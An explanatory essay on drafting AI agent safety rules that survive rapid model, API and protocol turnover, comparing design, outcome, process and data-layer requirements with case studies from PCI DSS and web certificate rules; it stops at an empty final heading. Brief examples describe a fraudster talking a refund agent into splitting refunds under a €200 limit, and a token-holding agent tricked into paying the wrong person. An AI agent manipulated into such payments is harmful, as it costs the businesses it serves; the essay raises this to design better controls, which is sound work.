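# Writing AI agent safety requirements that outlast changes in agent design

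## What an AI agent is made of, how fast it changes, and four ways to regulate it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage records, and some agents can spend money or delete data without a person approving each step. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies have begun to write safety requirements for agents.

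Those requirements have to remain applicable despite architectural churn, the rapid replacement of the models and software from which developers build agents. A developer can replace an agent's main parts within months, while a law or technical standard takes years to write and then stays in force for years more. If drafters name the parts on the market when they start, the finished text may describe parts that no one still uses. How long a requirement lasts therefore depends a good deal on which part of the agent it refers to.

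### The parts of an agent

An online shop, for example, might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for €60 back. The message goes first to the framework, the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools and runs its loop of actions (engineers also call it scaffolding or a harness). The framework combines the shop's refund policy, the customer's message and a list of available tools into one text. It sends this text to the model through the model interface, the format in which other software sends requests to a model and receives its answers.

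The model usually runs on the servers of the company that trained it and cannot open the shop's database itself. It can only reply with text, and here it replies with a request to look up the order. The framework looks up the order, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next replies may be requests for the delivery date, then the photograph of the kettle, then a payment of €60. Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe the same loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), where the agent may fetch data and tools for the model many times before returning an answer. The framework also keeps notes in a memory between steps, and sometimes between conversations, such as a note that this customer reported another broken kettle in spring.

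The agent makes each lookup and payment through a tool protocol, a shared format for finding and calling outside tools and data sources. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Each request also carries a credential, which is a key or token showing that the sender has the right to make it. The outside systems that receive these requests are the order database, the e-mail server and the payment service. Money leaves the shop's account only at the payment service, and all the earlier steps just pass text between programs.

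Official definitions tend to be shorter. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. This definition describes the refund agent adequately but omits the credentials and the payment service, which are the parts that change least.

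### How fast the parts turn over

Recent models have stayed in service for a little over a year. Anthropic's retirement page, *Model deprecations*, lists Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025 in its identifier, as retired on 5 August 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months, until 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the original GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. Some models last longer, such as a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI scheduled to shut down in October 2026. But Anthropic promises customers only 60 days' notice, and OpenAI promises six months for its generally available models. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. The shop must then move its refund agent to another model, which may interpret the same refund policy differently.

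The interfaces used to access models change too. In the October 2026 version of its interface, Anthropic removed "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A request that includes the setting now returns an error. Someone drafting requirements in 2024 could reasonably have required a temperature of zero for any agent that handles money, to make its behaviour more predictable. An operator using Anthropic's current interface could not comply with that requirement.

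OpenAI launched the Assistants API, a service for building agent-like applications, in November 2023, announced its end in August 2025 and shut it down on 26 August 2026. In OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, "threads" became "conversations", "runs" became "responses", and "run steps" became "items". OpenAI's servers carried out a run in the old service, but under the replacement the customer's own code manages the loop of tool calls, including what to do when a call fails. A requirement addressed to "the party that executes the run" would therefore have shifted from OpenAI to thousands of its customers without anyone amending it.

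Developers who followed the guide turned their assistants into "prompt" objects, which are stored bundles of instructions and settings. They then had to move again, because in June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down prompt objects too, on 30 November 2026, about three months after the assistants they replaced. The announcement also covered Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents on screen, which has the same shutdown date.

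Frameworks have been replaced just as quickly. In January 2025 Microsoft released version 0.4 of AutoGen, its framework for teams of cooperating agents. *AutoGen reimagined* (Microsoft, 2025) called the release a complete redesign. On 1 October, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was combining AutoGen with a second framework, Semantic Kernel, in a new product called Microsoft Agent Framework. The company told VentureBeat that the two older frameworks would still get bug fixes and security patches but no new features. When version 1.0 of the merged framework came out in April 2026, Microsoft (2026) told users of both older frameworks that it was time to migrate. Simple agents needed light rewriting. Systems with several agents needed more work because AutoGen had coordinated agents by passing events between them, while the new framework arranges their work as a graph of fixed steps.

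The tool protocol has the best-documented history, because its maintainers publish a list of changes with every version. The first version is dated 5 November 2024. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog of March 2025, the second version, dated 26 March, replaced the transport (the method by which messages travel between an agent and a remote tool) and added an authorisation scheme and batching, the sending of several requests as one. The next version, dated 18 June, removed batching after only twelve weeks. The Model Context Protocol's changelog of June 2025 also lists a new feature called elicitation, which lets a tool pause during a task to ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation. The version of 25 November 2025 made few breaking changes, and the Model Context Protocol's changelog of November 2025 lists mostly new features, including an experimental way to track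 long-running tasks.

The fifth version, dated 28 July 2026, broke compatibility with earlier versions in many ways, as the maintainers had warned in the Model Context Protocol's release-candidate announcement (2026). They removed the opening handshake, in which an agent and a tool server exchanged identifying details, along with the session, the record that linked one request to the next. They moved the eight-month-old task feature out of the core protocol and redesigned it. They also marked three other features for removal, including the protocol's own logging, according to the Model Context Protocol's changelog of July 2026.

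The change to elicitation in that version matters most for safety rules, because elicitation is a natural place to put human approval. Suppose the shop wants an employee to confirm every refund above €200. Under the June 2025 design, the payment tool sent an `elicitation/create` message over an open connection and waited for the reply. Under the July 2026 design, the tool returns a request for input, and the agent's software sends the original request again with the employee's reply attached. The employee sees the same question in both cases. A regulation that required the `elicitation/create` message would have gone out of date after thirteen months and held back an improvement. In the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, explained that Supabase's servers keep no sessions and so could not easily support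 the old form of elicitation. With the new form, its tools can prompt the user before running a query that would delete data.

A new MCP version is less abrupt than the closure of a hosted service. Two programs that both support the 2025 version can keep using it, whereas nobody can call the Assistants API any more. There are also signs that agent tools are becoming more stable. Before July 2026 the protocol had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. The maintainers have since promised to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. The gap between versions has also grown, from twelve weeks in spring 2025 to eight months before the latest version. Microsoft has promised backward compatibility for its merged framework. It is too early to tell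 whether these promises will be kept.

Even if everyone keeps them, twelve months is short compared with the time it takes to write a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, and its rules call for a review within five years of publication. European committees writing standards for the EU's AI Act have run later than planned. At ISO's usual pace, a committee that first met in November 2024, the month MCP appeared, would publish in November 2027. By December 2026, almost a year before publication, its members would have seen four revisions of MCP, the closure of the Assistants API, and AutoGen's redesign and subsequent move to maintenance. Anthropic would also have retired every Claude model it was offering through its own interface when the committee first met.

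### The parts that change slowly

Microsoft's notice to Semantic Kernel users also listed what they could keep. Existing connections to databases such as Postgres, Redis and Elasticsearch kept working through the merger, as one would expect, because the agent is only one of many programs that use those databases. The shop's website, warehouse and accountants all read the same order database, and replacing it would mean switching all of them over at once.

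Payment systems and access rights are also old by the same measure. ISO published the first edition of ISO 8583, its message format for card payments, in 1987. MCP relies on existing identity standards for authorisation, as Booth and colleagues point out. One is OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. OpenID Connect, which adds a way to prove who the user is, followed in 2014.

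Even the parts that change slowly do change. MCP's maintainers changed some detail of authorisation in every version after the first. In June 2025 they required agents to state which server a token is meant for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens for another. In November 2025 they added a new way for an agent's software to register itself, and in July 2026 they marked the older way for removal. A rule about how an agent obtains its credential would have gone out of date about as fast as the rest of the protocol. Throughout these changes, the payment service has still checked whether the credential permits the requested payment from the account, without needing to know which model or framework produced the request.

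### Four kinds of requirement

The standard way to sort regulations comes from Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*, in the *Law & Society Review*. It divides a firm's work into planning, acting, and the results of those actions, some of which harm other people. A regulator can intervene at any of these three stages. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan in a certain way but leaves the content of the plan largely to the firm, technology-based regulation prescribes how the firm must act, and performance-based regulation sets a limit on the results.

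A design rule, the technology-based kind, names the component, technique or setting to be used. For the refund agent, it might read: "Before issuing a refund above €200, the agent shall obtain confirmation from an employee by means of an `elicitation/create` message." An inspector can verify compliance in minutes, and a small shop knows exactly what to do. But as the history of `elicitation/create` shows, a protocol's maintainers can make the rule obsolete without knowing it exists.

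An outcome-based requirement states a result and leaves the means open, as in "No more than one in 10,000 refunds issued by the agent in any quarter may go to a person who was not entitled to it." This requirement doesn't depend on a particular model or protocol, but someone must be able to count wrongful refunds, and a successful fraud looks like an ordinary refund until somebody investigates. Measuring the error rate before release is also difficult. El Filali and Bedar stress in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that a test of an agent also measures the prompt format, the settings and the environment in which it runs, and that one correct result proves very little about a system that may fail the next time. An error rate measured in March may therefore no longer hold in April, after a change of model or framework.

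A process-based requirement, which corresponds to Coglianese and Lazer's management-based kind, obliges the organisation to assess, test, document and manage its own risks: "The operator shall identify the ways in which the agent could issue wrongful refunds, test for them before each change of model or framework, and keep the results for five years." Coglianese and Lazer thought this kind best suited to cases where firms differ too much for one prescribed technique and the regulator cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions fit AI agents, which partly explains why so much AI regulation takes this form. El Filali and Bedar find that the EU's AI Act and NIST's guidance both demand evaluation while leaving the method mostly to the developer. They approve because they think detailed rules about evaluation are fragile and soon obsolete. They base this on how fast the methods change,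 and offer no record of how long any such rule lasted. The weakness of process-based requirements is that a firm can carry out every step on paper and still run a dangerous agent, because the firm itself decides what counts as an adequate test.

A data-layer requirement governs access to data, credentials and consequential actions. The party that holds the data or carries out the action enforces the requirement, whatever software makes the request. An example is "The payment service shall reject any refund above €200 that does not carry the separate approval of a named employee." Because this requirement doesn't mention agents, it would apply equally to a clerk, a spreadsheet macro or whatever later replaces agents.

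Coglianese and Lazer's three types differ in *what* a rule prescribes. The data-layer kind specifies *where* a rule applies, so it is not a separate type in their scheme, and a drafter can combine it with any of theirs. The sample sentence is close to a design rule because it prescribes a particular control, a named person's approval. A drafter could instead set a result at the same point ("unapproved refunds above €200 shall not exceed €1,000 a year") or require a process ("the operator of the payment service shall decide, record and review each year who may approve refunds"). None of these three versions regulates the agent's internals. So when a data-layer rule outlasts a design rule written for the framework, the reason may be where it applies, since both can be equally prescriptive.

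A rule in this position misses harms that consist of words, or of actions that need no special permission, because they never reach the point where the rule applies. For example, the payment service can block a payment, but it cannot detect that the agent has wrongly told a customer that no refund is due.

### Three tests of survival

A requirement's age alone is weak evidence of success, because a requirement that has remained in force for decades may no longer work. A requirement survives a change in technology if it passes three tests.

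The text must still apply to the new system. The temperature rule fails this test, and so would a duty to log every "run step" in an interface that no longer has any. Drafters can often fix this with broader words, but broad words lead to disputes about whether they cover a new kind of system.

Someone outside the firm must still be able to check compliance. A rule could require operators to test each model before using it and allow auditors to repeat the tests. That wording fits any model, but auditors can't repeat the tests once the developer retires the model. Anthropic lists the loss of retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its retirement policy. Firms can also lose the platform where they keep their tests. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers ran and stored such tests, to close on 30 November 2026. A rule that requires operators to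 keep the full inputs and outputs of every test in their own storage holds up better than one that relies on running the tests again.

Following a requirement must also still reduce harm. Suppose the €200 limit at the payment service works as written, but a fraudster learns to talk the agent into five refunds of €190 each. The requirement still applies and the auditor finds every record in order, but the shop loses €950. Data-layer rules can fail this way too. The limit on a single refund was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the loss the shop cares about, and it worked only while nobody had a reason to split the sum.

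This last failure is the hardest to notice because nothing in the paperwork changes when it happens. To detect it, a regulator needs figures on harm from before and after the technology changed, and a way to separate the rule's effect from everything else that happened in those years. Few such figures exist for AI agents. In its January 2026 request for comments, NIST asked how much the effectiveness of security controls varies with changes to the model, the scaffolding software or the tools.

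## The payment card security standard and the retirement of an encryption protocol

Payment cards offer a longer record than AI agents do. Since the 2000s, businesses that accept cards have worked under one security standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), while the software around the cards has changed many times. PCI DSS contains a data-layer rule that still applies to software its drafters never saw. It also contained what was in effect a design rule, which took more than four years to retire. Both rules had the same authors and enforcers, so comparing them involves fewer confounding factors than most such comparisons.

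### Who writes the standard and who enforces it

American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2006 to maintain the standard. The current edition, version 4.0.1 of PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), has twelve principal requirements, ranging from network security to staff policies. PCI SSC issued nine versions between October 2008 and June 2024.

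Card brands and banks enforce the standard through their contracts, as *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes. A merchant needs an account with an acquirer, the bank that receives card payments on its behalf, and the acquirer demands proof of compliance to keep the account open. Banks must satisfy the card brands or risk losing their membership. A brand may also fine a merchant if non-compliance leads to a breach. US federal law does not require compliance, though some states, including Nevada and Minnesota, refer to the standard in their laws.

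The proof of compliance a merchant must provide depends on its size. Merchants that handle more than six million card transactions a year must have an outside assessor inspect them on site. Most online merchants are far smaller, and they fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pay a scanning firm to probe their website from outside every quarter.

### A scope that follows the card number

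PCI DSS covers any business that stores, processes or transmits card data, or whose systems could affect the security of that data. The long number on the front of the card brings a system into scope. PCI SSC lists places where the number may appear, including payment terminals, cloud software, printers, audio recordings and paper. Anything with an unrestricted connection to these systems is also in scope, so a shop that does not separate its payment systems from the rest of its network must protect the whole network. The scope is broad for good reason. Thieves took 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, and Rahaman and colleagues attribute the loss to insecure practices inside the company's network.

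Suppose a customer of the online shop types a card number into the chat with the refund agent. The framework puts the number into the text it sends to the model, and perhaps into the agent's memory. PCI DSS has no clause about models or frameworks, but it applies to both because they now handle card data. It also requires a shop that receives card data through an unintended channel either to secure that channel to the full standard or to securely delete the data and stop the channel from being used that way again. These requirements stay the same when the shop moves to another model or a new version of MCP.

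The shop must still confirm the scope once a year and after any significant change, and it has to consider whether each major replacement of software in the payment environment counts as one. Models are retired after little more than a year, so this paperwork could become a regular chore. Keeping card numbers away from the agent altogether is the easiest way to avoid it, and also the safest.

One rule about card data allows almost no discretion. Merchants may not keep "sensitive authentication data" after the bank approves or declines a payment, even if it is encrypted. This data consists of the full contents of the magnetic stripe, the three- or four-digit code printed on the card, and the PIN. Thieves who obtain it can counterfeit cards and make fraudulent purchases. Only card issuers and companies that support them may keep it, and they need a documented business reason.

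PCI SSC tells assessors to look for forgotten copies of the codes in transaction histories, debugging logs, databases and memory dumps, and suggests cutting them out of paper records with scissors. An agent's conversation log fits this list without amendment. The ban on keeping the codes is as prescriptive as a design rule, but it specifies which data must be deleted and when, without mentioning the software that holds them. It does depend on card technology, and would have nothing to apply to if issuers stopped printing codes, but cards change much more slowly than agent frameworks.

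The ban does less well on the second test of survival, whether someone outside the firm can check compliance. An outside scan cannot show what a shop keeps in its database, so for most merchants the only evidence is their own answer on the questionnaire.

### How SSL went out of date

PCI DSS also requires merchants to protect card numbers with "strong cryptography" when they cross public networks. Until 2015, the text gave as an example SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), a protocol that the browser company Netscape developed in the early 1990s to encrypt the connection between a browser and a website. Its successor, TLS (Transport Layer Security), reached version 1.1 in 2006 and version 1.2 in 2008. The binding phrase, "strong cryptography," was broad enough to cover all of these protocols. But a shop that used SSL could cite the standard's own example, so the example functioned in practice as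 a design rule.

In April 2014 NIST judged SSL and TLS 1.0 unsafe. Flaws in the protocols allowed an attacker between shopper and shop to decrypt their traffic, and NIST saw no patch that could adequately repair them. A year later, in April 2015, PCI SSC published version 3.1, which dropped the example and set 30 June 2016 as the last day firms could rely on SSL or "early TLS" for security. New systems had to use a later version of TLS from the start. In December 2015, PCI SSC's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) moved the deadline to 30 June 2018.

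PCI SSC delayed the migration to help merchants. In PCI SSC's *PCI Security Standards Council Revises Date for Migrating Off Vulnerable SSL* (2015), general manager Stephen Orfei said the change had proved technically simple but had raised many business problems. PCI SSC wanted to protect merchants, he said, but "not at the expense of turning away business". Merchants were already coping with mobile payments, the introduction of chip cards in the United States and a separate upgrade of browser encryption. Some payment companies also served thousands of customers abroad, all with different SSL and TLS settings.

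Online shops, which PCI SSC counted among the businesses most vulnerable to attack, could thus keep the weak protocols for two more years and still pass their scans. A scanning firm must ordinarily fail a site with a flaw of medium severity or worse, but PCI SSC let merchants submit a plan for reducing the risk and completing the migration, which the scanning firm would record as an exception. In *PCI DSS v3.2 & Migrating from SSL and Early TLS v1.1*, Catucci (2017) told customers of the scanning company Qualys that support for TLS 1.0 would count as a failure from May 2017. A merchant with a plan would still pass until 30 June 2018, so a process-based requirement replaced the ban for that period.

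Nobody seems to have measured the harm caused by the delay. In a bulletin, PCI SSC blamed a "slew of high-profile breaches" on weaknesses in the protocols, but it neither named nor counted the breaches. One of its three examples of such weaknesses, Heartbleed, was a bug in a widely used piece of TLS software, as the bulletin itself explains. A merchant could fix it with a software update and keep the old protocol.

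The retirement took four years and two months from NIST's verdict to the final deadline, and even then it was incomplete. Version 4.0.1 of the standard still lets payment terminals in shops use SSL and early TLS if someone can verify that no known attack works on the terminals. PCI SSC also could not turn the old protocols off itself, whereas a browser maker can make its browser refuse to connect over them.

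Under the current requirement, which contains no version numbers, the protocol must support "only secure versions or configurations" and must not fall back to insecure ones. SSL and early TLS appear by name in the accompanying guidance and in an appendix. Such broad wording does not specify who decides what is secure, a question PCI SSC had answered in 2015 by pointing to NIST's definition. Version 4.0 also added a process-based requirement, mandatory since 31 March 2025, that firms list every encryption protocol they use, follow news of weaknesses in each, and review the list and their replacement plans every year. If such a rule had been in force in 2014, merchants would at least have known where they were using SSL.

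### One control, two ways to prove it

Version 4.0, published in March 2022, also stated an objective for most requirements. A firm can take the "defined approach" and do what the requirement prescribes, or take the "customized approach" and meet the objective by other means. PCI DSS already had "compensating controls" for firms that could not meet a requirement because of a documented technical or business constraint. The customized approach is open to a firm that could meet the requirement as written but prefers another method.

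For encryption in transit, the defined approach requires the shop to accept only trusted keys and certificates, check that certificates are valid, allow only secure protocol versions, and use suitably strong encryption. The assessor reads the policies, inspects the server's settings, checks that card numbers are encrypted in real transmissions, and confirms that the server rejects keys it cannot verify.

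The objective behind all this is "Cleartext PAN cannot be read or intercepted from any transmissions over open, public networks," where PAN is the card number. Suppose the shop takes orders from a partner whose old equipment can only connect using TLS 1.0. The shop's server has to support TLS 1.0, so it fails the defined requirement. But the partner could encrypt each card number separately, with a modern method, before sending it. Anyone who broke the TLS connection would still be unable to read the card numbers. The shop could argue that it meets the objective, provided the assessor agrees that TLS 1.0 isn't being used to protect the data, since the standard still bars using early TLS for that purpose.

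| | Defined approach | Customized approach |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop must show | Settings and policies that match the requirement | A description of the control, a yearly risk analysis with senior management's approval, its own test results, and evidence that the control keeps working |
| Level of protection | As the requirement prescribes | At least equal to the defined requirement |
| Who writes the assessor's tests | PCI SSC, in advance | The assessor, for this control alone |
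| Limits on the assessor | The usual rules on independence | No testing of a control that the assessor helped to design |
| Who may use it | Any merchant | Only firms that undergo a full assessment |

PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach* therefore makes the firm responsible for showing that its method is good enough before the assessor tests anything. This suits a large payment company with a risk department. A small shop that fills in the questionnaire cannot use the customized approach unless it arranges a full assessment.

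The sentence about cleartext card numbers could easily outlast TLS. It is worded like an outcome-based requirement, but nobody measures the outcome, because a successful eavesdropper leaves no trace on the shop's server. The assessor examines the control and the firm's reasoning instead. In practice, the customized approach is mostly a process-based requirement with a stated result, and it is only as good as the assessor. PCI SSC also excluded some rules from this approach, including the ban on keeping authentication data.

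### How well the assessments work

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning companies by building a fake online shop with 35 security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as verification codes left in the database. PCI SSC's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 before passing. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on PCI SSC's approved list, at prices from about $240 to $2,995 a year. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

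The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found seven. All six certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The shop still had seven of the detectable flaws when the best scanner certified it, and 25 when the worst did. None of the six detected that the shop accepted passwords over an unencrypted connection. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which PCI SSC's scanning guide treats as an automatic failure, but four passed the shop anyway. The researchers point out that a lenient scanner may win more customers than a strict one.

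They then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a gentler scan that covered 17 of the flaws. In May 2019, 86% of the sites had at least one flaw for which they should have lost their certificate. The most common, on 63% of sites, was failing to check whether scripts loaded from other companies' servers had been altered, and attackers can exploit that only with some effort. Plainly dangerous flaws were rarer. On 14% of sites, sensitive information could travel unencrypted, and 5% exposed a database to the internet.

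The same survey gives the best available evidence on the retirement of SSL. Ten months after the final deadline, 62% of the sites still supported TLS 1.0. The 86% does not include this flaw, because the researchers scored it as low severity. Most visitors to these sites would have connected with a newer version, and the researchers suspect that the owners kept the old one for customers with old devices. But to pass all four approved scanners, the researchers had to switch off TLS 1.0 in their fake shop. Either many real sites had passed weaker scans, or their banks were not reading the scan reports closely.

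The study did not test on-site audits, which large merchants must undergo, and it assumed that the real websites had passed their scans. Because it measured flaws, it cannot show how many thefts the standard prevented. But it does show how much the standard relies on trusting merchants' own answers. The longest questionnaire for merchants had 340 questions, and a scanner could check the answers to 31 of them.

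Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS and investigates breaches, has published the longest series on compliance. Among the organisations it assessed, full compliance at the interim check rose from 48.4% in 2015 to 55.4% in 2016, according to Information Security Buzz. By 2019 it had fallen to 27.9%, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*, which cites Verizon's data. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report Key Insights* (2024) reports that about half of organisations could keep up regular security testing, and about the same share could maintain secure systems and software. The 2024 figures measure the ability to sustain these practices, so they do not continue the earlier series. Verizon also sells help with compliance, and its clients are not a random sample of merchants.

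Verizon's strongest claim for the standard is that no organisation whose card breach it had investigated by 2017 was fully compliant at the time of the breach. According to eWeek, Verizon's 2018 report added that only 8.4% of breached organisations had the required logging and monitoring in place. Both findings are consistent with compliance preventing breaches, but they also have a simpler explanation. One missing control is enough to lose full compliance, and investigators who know that a break-in has happened look harder for missing controls than routine assessors do. Target counted as compliant when thieves stole 40 million card numbers from it. A convincing test would compare similar merchants with and without the standard, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

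### What PCI SSC has said about AI agents

PCI SSC's first guidance on AI, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), lets assessors use AI as a tool but keeps a qualified human in charge of every assessment. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* followed, in September 2025 according to Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools*, and covers AI in payment systems themselves. Its only "must" is that AI systems meet whatever PCI requirements already apply to them. The rest is advice, such as giving an agent its own narrow credentials, not letting it give approvals that call for a manager, and treating it as a possible "malicious insider" when planning for security incidents.

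The advice on records can conflict with the ban on keeping authentication data. PCI SSC wants firms to log an agent's actions and, where possible, the prompts and reasoning behind them. If a customer has typed the code from the back of a card into the chat, a complete log of the prompt will contain it. The shop would have to remove the code before writing the log. The older rule still works as intended, since it applies clearly to a kind of record that hardly existed when PCI SSC wrote the rule.

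Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, complains that version 4.0.1 does not address agents that query databases or call tools through MCP. Its text does not mention them, but its scope rule covers any agent that touches card data. PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) called AI a critical focus area, and Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that PCI SSC took comments on version 4.0.1 in June and July 2026. A new chapter on agents could help small firms, but if it named today's protocols, it might become outdated as the SSL example did.

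The more serious gap concerns payments that expose no card data. PCI SSC suggests giving agents payment tokens or single-use card numbers, which are of little value to a thief. An agent that holds only a token can still be tricked into paying the wrong person, and that payment would not violate the standard. Limits on how much an agent may spend, how often and with which merchant would reduce this risk. PCI SSC recommends such limits but notes that they are outside the scope of its requirements.

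## Website certificates revised by ballot, and a password rule that lingered

PCI SSC took more than four years to retire SSL, partly because it had no power to disable the protocol. Browser makers, by contrast, can make their browsers reject the certificates that prove a website's identity. Together with the companies that issue certificates, they have maintained very specific rules for them since 2011, publishing a new version about every seven weeks.

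Since the 1980s, organisations have made people change their passwords every few months, and many continued long after researchers had shown how little this achieved. Website certificate rules have a very different history, but the two cases are easy to compare because the central rule in each is a maximum age for a credential.

### How browsers enforce the rules

When a customer opens the online shop's website, the shop's server sends the browser a certificate, a small file that ties the shop's web address to a cryptographic key. A certificate issuer signs this file after checking that the shop controls the address. The browser checks the address, the validity dates and the signature. It accepts the signature only if it leads back to an issuer on the browser's or operating system's list of trusted issuers. If a check fails, the customer sees a full-page warning instead of the shop.

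Certificate issuers follow the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026). The Forum is a voluntary group of issuers and browser makers. According to its *Bylaws*, it has no regulatory power, and the requirements bind issuers only once browser makers adopt and enforce them. Browser makers do this by requiring compliance from every issuer on their lists of trusted issuers. If an issuer were removed from these lists, its certificates would be of little use to customers, because visitors to their websites would see a warning.

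Any voting member can propose a change if two others endorse it. Members discuss the proposal for at least a week and then vote for a week. It passes if two-thirds of the issuers and a majority of the browser makers who vote are in favour. After that, members have 30 or 60 days to declare any patents that the change would involve.

Apple proposed the most important recent change, and Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed it. Formal discussion began on 28 January 2025. In April, 25 issuers voted yes, none voted no and five abstained, and all four participating browser makers voted yes (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The patent review produced no objections, and the change took effect on 16 May, just over fifteen weeks after discussion began (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025). By August 2026, the requirements had gone through 110 numbered versions, compared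 with nine for PCI DSS over a similar period.

Browser makers have used their power to remove issuers. In March 2024 the issuer Entrust discovered that it had left a required field out of about 26,000 certificates. The rules required it to revoke them within five days. Entrust at first declined, arguing that the error was harmless and that revocation would disrupt its customers. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises, and Mozilla followed. The cut-off took effect in November 2024, and two months later Entrust agreed to sell its public certificate business to Sectigo.

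Chrome let Entrust's existing certificates run until they expired, to give websites time to switch issuers. Under the lifetime limit at the time, the last of them could have remained valid until December 2025. With a 47-day limit, the same removal would take less than seven weeks. Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to punish an issuer without harming its customers.

### From five years to 47 days

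| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | First version of the requirements |
| April 2015 | 39 months | Scheduled in the first version |
| March 2018 | 825 days | Ballot in 2017 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple's own decision, later written into the requirements |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | Ballot in 2025 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | Ballot in 2025 |
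| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | Ballot in 2025 |

Issuers did not always agree to these cuts. They voted down a limit of about thirteen months in early 2017 and accepted 825 days a few weeks later. A second proposal for roughly annual renewal failed in 2019 because most issuers opposed it, though the browser makers supported it. One argument for it was that some issuers had backdated certificates to avoid earlier deadlines, which the CA/Browser Forum (2019) said had happened several times. Issuers gain less from backdating when the permitted lifetime is shorter.

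Apple then acted without a ballot, announcing in February 2020 that its devices would reject any certificate issued from September onwards with a lifetime above 398 days. No issuer could sell a certificate that failed on every iPhone, so the limit applied in practice to the whole web. The Forum added it to the requirements that July in a ballot called "Browser Alignment". Issuers who voted in 2025 knew that browser makers might impose the plan anyway if they refused, so the lack of "no" votes is weak evidence that they all liked it.

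In December 2026 the limit is 200 days, though certificates issued before 15 March 2026 can still run for their original term. Stanford University IT told its users that most major browsers had begun, or would soon begin, to flag certificates that exceed the limit. Some issuers are well ahead of the schedule. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, already limits its standard certificate to 90 days. It will move to 64 days on 10 February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), and to 45 days a year later.

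The argument for shorter lifetimes is that a certificate reflects the facts on the day it is issued, and those facts can change. The shop might later sell its web address, or a former hosting company might keep a copy of the key. Either way, someone else could impersonate the address until the certificate expires. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably detect this in time, whereas they always check the expiry date. The 2025 ballot cites research showing that such outdated certificates are a real risk, but it does not estimate how many impersonations the earlier cuts prevented.

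### Why automation makes the next change cheaper

A person can renew a certificate by hand once a year. A 47-day limit would require at least eight renewals a year, and in practice about twelve, since Let's Encrypt advises renewing when two-thirds of the lifetime has passed. Most operators will therefore leave renewal to software. The software asks the issuer for a certificate, receives a random code, and places it at the shop's web address. If the issuer finds the code there, it sends the new certificate, which the software installs.

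Once this works, a shorter lifetime only means that the software runs more often. According to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025), most users who automate will not have to change anything. The exceptions are users whose scripts renew after a fixed number of days. A script set to 60 days would renew a 64-day certificate four days before it expired, but a 45-day certificate would have expired fifteen days before the script ran. A script that renews after two-thirds of the lifetime works with both. The issuer can also tell the shop's software when to renew, so it can have certificates renewed early in an emergency.

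Other changes become easier too. An attacker who diverts internet traffic can fool an issuer into finding the code on the wrong server, so the requirements now make issuers check from several places around the world. Let's Encrypt planned to raise its number of remote checkpoints from four to six in November 2026. The shop's software answers the extra requests automatically, and Let's Encrypt expected "little to no impact to users", according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026).

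Changes in cryptography will be a harder test. Like a design rule, the August 2026 version of the requirements prescribes specific technology, permitting only RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits and keys on three named elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break all of these, and the Forum will have to amend the list before websites can use certificates with quantum-resistant keys. Short lifetimes will then help, because the last certificates with old keys will expire within 47 days of being issued. Under the 2012 limit, they could have remained valid for 60 months.

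The Forum votes often, but a change can still take years. It first voted to phase out SHA-1, an ageing function used in digital signatures, in October 2014. It did not vote to end the last permitted uses in certificates and revocation lists until February 2026.

### Ninety-day passwords

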